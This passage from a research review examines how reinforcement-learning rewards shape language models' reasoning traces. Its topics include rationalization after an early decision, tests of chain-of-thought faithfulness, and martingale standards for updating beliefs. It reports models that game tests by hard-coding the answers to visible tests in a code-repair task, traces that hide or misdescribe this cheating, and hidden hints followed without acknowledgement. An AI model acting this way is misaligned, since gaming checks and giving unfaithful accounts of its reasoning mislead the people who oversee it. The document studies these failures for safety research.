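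If the first lift uncovers the cylinder, the agent scores best by answering on the second turn, so the reward doesn't favour late answers in themselves. But the lopsided penalties can teach an agent to wait too long. On five of the training tasks, a variant that played new games before every update ended half of its episodes without an answer, compared with 18% for the standard version.

### Agents that answer against their own beliefs

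Before training, the models often guessed even when their belief line listed several answers. When the evidence was also insufficient, they answered on 3–68% of turns, depending on the model and task. After RLVB, they did so on 0.1–2.2%. The reward is computed without the belief line, but each update reinforces the whole turn, including that line.

Sin and colleagues trained three models on seven games and tested them on new versions of those games (HiddenGames), on picture puzzles seen through a small moving window (Pro-Worlds) and on tasks in simulated kitchens (RoboQuest). This table shows their average accuracy. In the fourth row, a language model that knew the hidden answer scored each stated belief, and the outcome earned a separate reward.

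| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| None, with a belief line | 28.8% | 20.9% | 38.4% |
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| Outcome and judged beliefs | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

The comparison with outcome-only training is confounded. The outcome-only agents wrote no belief line, and RLVB's training games included some of the teacher's own moves. Outcome-only training had also made little progress. After 50 updates, 19–53% of its groups contained no winning episode and so gave no training signal.

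RLVB's gain came from agents gathering more evidence before answering. On HiddenGames, the share of episodes ending in an answer backed by sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51%. With the same amount of evidence, the trained agents were no more accurate than the untrained ones. In one game, an agent correctly ruled out cups 1, 2 and 3, then lifted cup 4 and revealed the orange cylinder it was looking for. It misread the colour as yellow and answered cup 5.

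Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding the belief line directly. This belief term penalizes a line for leaving out answers the evidence allows, for keeping answers it excludes, and for implying the wrong next action. With cups 2 and 4 remaining, "cups 2, 4" scores −0.07, "all" scores −2.64 and "cup 4" scores −9.92. The ablation used Qwen3-VL-4B and a smaller set of training samples than the main runs:

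| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a belief line | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Action term | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Action and belief terms | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Belief term | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

Rewarding accurate statements of belief did not teach the model when to answer. The action term did, without any reward for the statements.

### What RLVB would miss

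RLVB discourages an agent from acting on an early decision, but the agent can still make one. It could choose cup 4 at the start, list every cup as possible, lift the others and then name cup 4. It would earn the same reward as an agent that hadn't decided in advance. Their rewards would differ only if the evidence ruled out cup 4 and the first agent kept its answer, which would bring a penalty of 200. RLVB therefore penalizes refusing to revise, which is closer to the definition of rationalization than any measure of timing.

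The trained agents still didn't revise reliably. On the cups game and two similar tabletop tasks, once the belief line named a single answer, they answered about as often when the evidence was insufficient (78.5% of turns) as when it was sufficient (78.6%). Qwen3-VL-4B sometimes checked first, and in the cups game it lifted the cup it had named in 46 of 48 such checks. But when the named answer was wrong, the next belief line repeated it 66% of the time. The model may have stuck to its first guess, or it may have misread the images again.

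The same model looks more discerning across the HiddenGames tasks, but mostly because of the mix of tasks. It answered on 66% of single-answer turns when the evidence was sufficient and on 32% when it wasn't. The 32% combines 73% on the tabletop tasks with 6.5% on two other games, where the evidence almost never became sufficient.

RLVB also needs a task whose rules allow a program to compute the correct belief. In mathematics, even such a program wouldn't help, because the question already contains all the evidence. The exact probability of the right answer is therefore 1 before the model writes anything, and a teacher acting on that probability would favour answering immediately, even if the model could only guess. A useful version would need a measure of how confident a model should be after a given amount of reasoning, which the rules of mathematics don't provide.

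Training on games with known probabilities might still build a habit that carries over. Accuracy on RoboQuest, where no exact probabilities are available, rose by 14–33 percentage points. Sin and colleagues didn't test whether the habit extends to purely written reasoning.

### Three tests of where the answer comes from

The second approach needs no correct belief to compare against. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether the information that determines an answer travels from the question through the trace, or goes straight from the question to the answer. With *Q* for the question, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer, they define three properties:

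- **Sufficiency:** the trace settles the answer, so the remaining uncertainty *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the question says almost nothing more about the answer, so the mutual information *I*(*Q*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the trace violates this.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

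They measure sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate model and computing that model's uncertainty about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the model's prediction of its answer. If these effects add up to 2 for the question, 7 for the trace and 1 for the answer's own tokens, the question's share is 0.2 and the trace's share is 0.7. A low question share indicates completeness, and a high trace share indicates necessity.

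These two measures are nearly opposites because the three shares always sum to 1. They can't provide much independent evidence, even though they represent distinct properties. A longer trace also contributes more terms to the sum, which could raise its share without making the reasoning more important.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, while a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. The uncertainty and gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order. Another necessity measure, which blocks access to the trace and records how far the answer probabilities shift, ranked them in the opposite order. With only two models, a measure could get the order right by chance.

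### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues then changed how GRPO learns from each trace, while leaving the sampled responses, rewards and advantages alone. Their methods restrict attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, or otherwise weaken the direct route from question to answer:

| Method | Change during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't draw directly on the question |
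| Gradient mask | They can, but the update doesn't reinforce this route |
| CoT gradient | Only trace tokens contribute directly to parameter changes |
| FACT | A disturbance to the question's internal representation makes it less reliable |

They first trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic questions that included a number "a Stanford professor guessed". The guess was right 75% of the time, so copying it gave about 75% accuracy. During ordinary GRPO training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its traces seldom contained the guessed number. The number appeared in the traces much more often with all four methods. CoT gradient also made the model substantially more accurate when the guess was wrong.

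The measure of transparency is weak here because it only checks whether the trace contains the guessed number. A model that follows the hint and writes that number in the trace will pass, even if the trace doesn't show where the number came from.

A second test changed the number either in the question or in the trace and compared the effects on the answer:

(effect in the trace − effect in the question) / (sum of the two effects)

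For instance, effects of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.5. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary GRPO, while three of the methods kept it near or above zero. FACT improved it less consistently. The answers therefore depended more on the number in the trace, but the model could still have copied that number from the hint and made up a calculation to match.

In the code-repair task, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters received a faulty program and some visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected answers to the visible tests. With every training method, nearly all of the 4-billion-parameter model's solutions passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. After ordinary GRPO, the traces almost never showed the table. CoT gradient, the update mask and FACT made the table appear in the traces far more often, but the gradient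 mask didn't.

This makes the cheating easier to catch, but the traces don't necessarily describe it as cheating. One printed trace describes real bugs in the program and a plan to fix them, but then gives the table of test answers instead of a corrected version. A trace that includes a draft of the final code satisfies the measure, even if the explanation before the draft is misleading.

The mathematics experiment tested whether the effect carries over to a new kind of influence. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained without hints, then given wrong ones in testing. CoT gradient matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy on questions without hints. It didn't reduce the influence of wrong hints, which the model followed about as often as with GRPO, but it made that influence more visible. Among responses that followed a hint, acknowledgements became rarer during GRPO training. With CoT gradient,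 explicit acknowledgements stayed stable and implicit mentions reached about 90%.

### An early decision can still pass through the trace

A model that decides early can pass all three tests by writing its answer in the trace and copying it from there. The trace then determines the final answer, the question adds nothing further, and changing the written answer changes the final one, even if the surrounding argument is invented. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CASE* that making the trace alone determine the answer may produce traces that "simply reveal the answer".

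In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) removed the question before the model answered, so that it had to rely on the trace alone, and rewarded traces that made the correct answer more likely. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version that could still see the question. They argue that on hard problems a model can't work out the answer while reading the question, so it has to use the trace for reasoning. This argument doesn't cover easy questions or guesses. The traces also helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, predict the answers. They take this as evidence of reasoning in ordinary language, but a trace that plainly stated the answer would also help GPT-2.

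Blocking attention to the question leaves another gap that removing the question closes. The model's internal activity at each trace token already depends on the question, so an early decision could reach the answer through that activity without appearing in the trace's words. Wang and colleagues block attention to the question while the model is answering but keep this activity, because doing so gave better accuracy and faithfulness scores than deleting the question.

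To detect a model that decides early, researchers would have to test the steps of its trace separately. They could change a step before the answer first appears and let the model continue, as in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, to see whether its answer changes. They could also probe the model's internal activity for the answer before the trace begins. A successful probe would be suggestive at most, because *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* interprets its own probes as reading concepts that are enough to determine the answer, not a stored copy of it. If the probe predicted the answer and changing the early steps didn't alter it, the model would probably have decided first, even if its final answer depended entirely on the last line of the trace.

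## The same traces under different rewards, and how much a sound reasoner should waver

CoVo, sparse PACR, progressive confidence shaping and ProFIL all score some feature of the belief trajectory, which allows a direct comparison on the example traces. (ETR and similar rewards use uncertainty about the next token, so these traces don't determine their scores.) The table adds three traces:

- **Jump at the start** goes 0.10, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99.
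- **GRADUAL, padded** continues for six more checkpoints at 0.99.
- **EARLY, wrong** has EARLY's beliefs in the rival answer and ends in that answer.

The CoVo column shows each trace's own score under the linear version, before averaging with other traces that share its answer. The shaping column sets η to 1. The ProFIL column shows the share of padding, so lower is better.

| Trace | CoVo | Sparse PACR | Shaping | ProFIL padding |
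|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| GRADUAL | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| WAVERING | −0.17 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Jump at the start | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| GRADUAL, padded | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EARLY, wrong | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

All four designs give GRADUAL a better score than WAVERING, but their scores for EARLY differ. CoVo gives it the highest possible score, shaping gives it almost nothing, ProFIL gives it the worst possible score, and sparse PACR gives it the same score as GRADUAL.

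Since traces on the same question share a starting belief, the fairer comparison is between GRADUAL and the jump at the start. Shaping then scores GRADUAL higher by less than 0.2 instead of almost 0.6, but CoVo still scores the jump much higher.

CoVo and ProFIL also have opposite effects on padding. GRADUAL's CoVo score more than triples when the model keeps writing after it is sure, because every extra step counts as consistent and makes the undecided part a smaller share of the trace. ProFIL would filter out the same text.

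The last row is the most worrying, since this model fixes on a wrong answer before writing anything and never reconsiders. The designs treat it differently because they differ in whose answer they track:

| Design | Answer tracked | Can a wrong trace earn the process reward? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVo | The trace's own | Yes, as much as a correct one | Every trace with that answer |
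| Sparse PACR | The correct one | Yes, up to 0.1, for steps that raise belief in the correct answer | The single trace |
| Shaping | The correct one | Yes, if belief in the correct answer rises along the way | The single trace |
| ProFIL | The correct one | No | The single trace |

Choosing between these designs requires some idea of how much a sound reasoner's belief should move.

### A standard for changing one's mind

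Probability theory provides a standard for how a sound reasoner's confidence should change. A Bayesian reasoner, which updates beliefs by the rules of probability, can't expect its confidence in an answer to rise or fall on average. If its confidence were 0.60 but it expected the next step to bring it to 0.70 on average, it should already be 0.70 confident. Its present confidence therefore equals the average of the levels it might have after the next step. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

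Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive from this how much belief should move. For a question with two possible answers and a belief π in one of them, they define:

movement = sum over the steps of (new π − old π)²

uncertainty = π(1 − π)

Their theorem is that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, someone watches two fair coins land one after the other and follows the probability of two heads, which starts at 0.25:

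| Coins | Belief | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. No uncertainty remains at the end.

The proof is short. Let π′ be the belief after the next step. Multiplying out the terms gives:

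(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages to zero because the reasoner already knows 2π − 1, and the average of π − π′ is zero when belief is a martingale. Movement therefore equals the fall in uncertainty on average, both at each step and over the whole trace.

This limits how much a sound reasoner should waver. Its expected movement can't exceed its starting uncertainty, which is 0.25 for an even choice. A swing from 0.30 to 0.70 counts as 0.16 of movement, so a sound reasoner can make at most about one and a half such swings on average. But a reasoner that becomes more certain on average also has to move by a matching amount, so a reward that always favours less movement will eventually favour too little.

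Here are the figures for the example traces. Uncertainty falls by the same amount in all three because beliefs of 0.10 and 0.90 are equally uncertain.

| Trace | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 0.002 | 0.080 |
| GRADUAL | 0.162 | 0.080 |
| WAVERING | 1.296 | 0.080 |

### Why one trace can't settle the matter

The theorem is about averages over everything that could have happened, and a single trace shows only one possibility, so these numbers can't be taken at face value. If they could, they would mean that EARLY changes far too little, GRADUAL twice as much as it should, and WAVERING sixteen times as much.

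Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe makes victory slightly more likely, and a single gaffe reduces its probability to zero. A model that recalls an answer and then checks it is similar. Suppose that of every eleven traces that start at 0.90, ten climb to 0.99 as EARLY does, and in the eleventh a check fails and belief drops to 0. The average final belief is exactly 0.90. The ten steady traces have very little movement, the eleventh has movement of about 0.87, and average movement matches the average fall in uncertainty.

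A rationalizing model could write the same ten traces, but its checks would never fail. To detect this, researchers need many traces, including some where the first answer was wrong. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that small movement in a single case can never justify concluding that a reasoner is unsound, because some sound process would commonly produce it.

Large movement is more informative. The chance that a sound reasoner's movement reaches a given level is at most the starting uncertainty divided by that level. For WAVERING, that limit is 0.09/1.30, or 7%. Augenblick and Rabin's tighter bound puts the 5% cutoff at 1.64 for a starting belief of 0.10, so even WAVERING's movement of 1.30 is below the cutoff. A researcher who picked WAVERING out of thousands of traces for its swings would have even less reason to call the model unsound.

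The standard can also misjudge calculations such as long multiplication, where the result is predictable before the model can state it. Every trace there could look like GRADUAL, with movement twice the fall in uncertainty, even if nothing were wrong.

### Belief in the final answer should rise

Many early-answering studies track the answer the model eventually gives. Belief in that answer tends to rise even for a perfectly sound reasoner, because tracking only the final answer selects the cases where belief in it went up. Whenever the two coins both land heads, for example, belief in two heads has risen from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1, though nobody could have predicted that rise before the flips.

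Something similar holds for the correct answer. If a Bayesian's beliefs are well calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 0.25 are right a quarter of the time, then on questions where the answer is correct:

average belief after the step = π + (expected squared movement) / π

In the coin example, the first toss moves belief by 0.25 either way, so the expected squared movement is 0.0625. The formula gives 0.25 + 0.0625/0.25 = 0.50, the correct value. Yoon and colleagues prove a closely related result, that steps written with the answer in view raise belief in that answer on average.

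A rising curve is therefore normal. A nearly flat curve that starts at 0.90 is also normal, since it has little room to rise. To test for the martingale property, researchers must choose which answer to track without looking at how the trace ends.

But a sound reasoner's belief in the correct answer doesn't rise at every step. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and a reasoner receives five clues, each pointing to the correct answer with probability 3/4. A sound reasoner weighs all five and ends up right 90% of the time. A biased reasoner adopts the answer the first clue points to and treats every later clue as support, so it is right 75% of the time.

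Sparse PACR gives the sound reasoner an average bonus of 0.75, because a quarter of the clues lower its belief in the correct answer. The biased reasoner gets 1 when its first clue is right and 0 when it is wrong, which also averages 0.75. The bonus therefore favours neither reasoner, and only the outcome reward favours the sound one.

In this example, CoVo's linear score favours the biased reasoner, whose traces get the maximum score whether they are right or wrong. The sound reasoner loses credit whenever the clues put the other answer ahead for a while, even though its willingness to change its mind makes it more accurate.

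### Tests on language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a language model's current belief predicts how that belief will change. They fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × current belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a sound reasoner. If *M* is 0.10, a belief of 0.8 rises by 0.06 more per step, on average, than a belief of 0.2. A positive score means strong beliefs tend to grow stronger and weak ones weaker, which the researchers call entrenchment, while a negative score means beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

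The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, debates about values from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. GPT-4o estimated the model's belief at each step of its reasoning. With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on the value debates. Oddly, all three negative scores came from prompts to stick to the initial view.

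Larger scores in either direction went with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues present this as evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy, but harder questions or weaker models could produce the same correlation, and their statistical controls may not fully rule this out. They found no such relationship for the decisions on papers.

The judge also measured belief as expressed in the text. If a model's argument becomes more one-sided as it goes on, the judge may report growing confidence even if forced answers would show no change. The score would then reflect the style of the justification, which is relevant to rationalization but isn't a change in belief.

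The study included DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model, though it didn't systematically examine reinforcement learning on reasoning. R1, which had much more of that training, scored lower than V3 in all six chain-of-thought comparisons where the model wasn't told to stick to its view. On paper decisions without a system prompt, for example, R1 scored 0.068 and V3 scored 0.103. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that outcome training can reduce entrenchment. The comparison didn't test process rewards.

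When new data arrives between decisions, models can make the opposite error and update too much. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments over ten rounds and saw each round's result. Their beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and the Martingale Score was negative. The first update was about three times as large as later ones. The two results are compatible because these models were responding to new measurements, while those in the earlier study were mostly responding to their own text.

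Akke and colleagues also found that measurement error makes a sound reasoner look too changeable. If the measured belief is too high by chance at one step, it will probably fall at the next. With a noise variance of σ², the score of a perfectly sound reasoner becomes:

*M* = −σ² / (variance of the true beliefs + σ²)

Measurement noise also adds 2σ² to the movement at each step. In simulations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with noisy measurements, the uncorrected score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002. Independent measurement errors lower the score, so they can't explain the positive scores in the earlier study.

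Sampling error can be a serious problem for early answering. On Countdown, Gai and colleagues estimated belief from ten forced answers at each checkpoint. If the true belief stays at 0.50, each estimate has a variance of 0.025. Chance alone then adds 0.05 of movement per step, or 0.25 over the five steps between six checkpoints, which equals a sound reasoner's entire allowance. Reading the probability directly avoids this error.

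The correction for movement can count real changes of mind as measurement error, because it estimates noise from how often a rise is followed by a fall. Applied to WAVERING alone, it would subtract about 2.2 from a movement of 1.3. The overreaction that Akke and colleagues found remained after the correction, which makes their result more convincing.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property without a reasoning trace. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same commonsense question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average beliefs drifted over roughly the first five answers, then stabilized. Starting with five independently sampled answers in the prompt greatly reduced the drift. Further training with a penalty for inconsistent beliefs also reduced it without lowering accuracy, so developers can train directly towards this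 standard.

Doing so wouldn't prevent a model from deciding first and rationalizing later. A model whose confidence stays at 0.90 from beginning to end has no movement, no fall in uncertainty and a Martingale Score of zero, so it passes both tests. The tests do catch a model that starts at 0.70 and raises its confidence to 0.99 on every question, because only about 70% of those answers would be right if the first belief was well calibrated.

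The movement test also can't detect any error in a step that starts from 0.50, because 2π − 1 is then zero. It can also miss errors that cancel over a trace. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) simulates a person who reacts too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The person's movement is too high early on, when the evidence is weak, and too low later. Researchers should therefore test each stage of a trace separately.

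### When a reward should teach deciding first

A process reward should teach a model to decide first if it meets three conditions:

1. Among traces on the same question, an earlier commitment point earns a higher reward.
2. Deciding early costs little accuracy, or the reward doesn't depend on accuracy.
3. The model already writes some traces that commit early, since GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples.

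The last two are close to the factors that Gai and colleagues identified. Early guessing does little harm when reasoning utility is low, and when traces with growing confidence are rare, training has mostly early guesses to reinforce.

In the example with five clues, guessing from the first clue is right 75% of the time, and weighing all five is right 90% of the time. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and only early deciders get a bonus. If the bonus requires a correct answer, it must exceed 0.20 before guessing earns more on average. If wrong traces can also get it, it must exceed 0.15. Without an outcome reward, any bonus makes guessing earn more. The same is true on questions the model always gets right, because deciding early doesn't lower its accuracy there.

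Here is how the main designs compare on the first two conditions:

| Reward | Does committing earlier earn more? | What discourages a bad guess? |
|---|---|---|
| CoVo (linear) | Yes | Nothing directly, since there is no answer key |
| ETR | Hardly at all in long traces | Wrong answers get no bonus and lose the outcome reward |
| InfoDensity | Possibly, if a fixed answer makes the text more predictable | Wrong answers get no bonus |
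| PACR | Sparse: no. Dense: slightly, if later gains count for less | Wrong answers lose most of the reward |
| Progress measured with a prover | No | A wrong guess usually lowers the prover's success rate |
| Progressive confidence shaping | No, a jump halfway earns the most | The outcome reward |
| Shaping with the sign reversed | Yes | The outcome reward, unless every trace in the group is right |
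| Length penalties and S-GRPO | Yes, if the model then stops | Wrong answers lose the outcome reward |
| ProFIL | No, unless the model also stops sooner | Wrong answers earn nothing |
| RLVB | No | Guessing without enough evidence costs far more than another look |

ETR's bonus can add as much to the reward as the outcome does, but its size can be misleading because nearly all of it depends on how far uncertainty falls rather than when. Timing would matter mainly in short traces, or in groups where every answer is correct and the traces are otherwise very similar.

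The third condition depends on the model and the questions. DeepSeek-R1 often has its answer from the start on recall questions, so a reward for early commitment would often reinforce this, though deciding early usually does little harm there. The small models that Garcia tested on grade-school mathematics rarely had the answer that early. The risk is greatest between these cases, where first guesses are often right but reasoning would correct many of the wrong ones.

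To rationalize, a model also has to keep writing after it decides, and length penalties, S-GRPO and ProFIL all discourage that. When Parekh and Goyal trained a model to use software tools, the number of tasks it resolved with a single block of planning rose from 1 of 68 to 8 of 68.

CoVo's linear version is the clearest case of a reward that could encourage a model both to decide early and to keep writing afterwards, although the averaging that Zhang and colleagues use weakens the pressure on any single trace. The reversed form of progressive confidence shaping puts more direct pressure on each trace, but a model could satisfy it with an answer and no reasoning.
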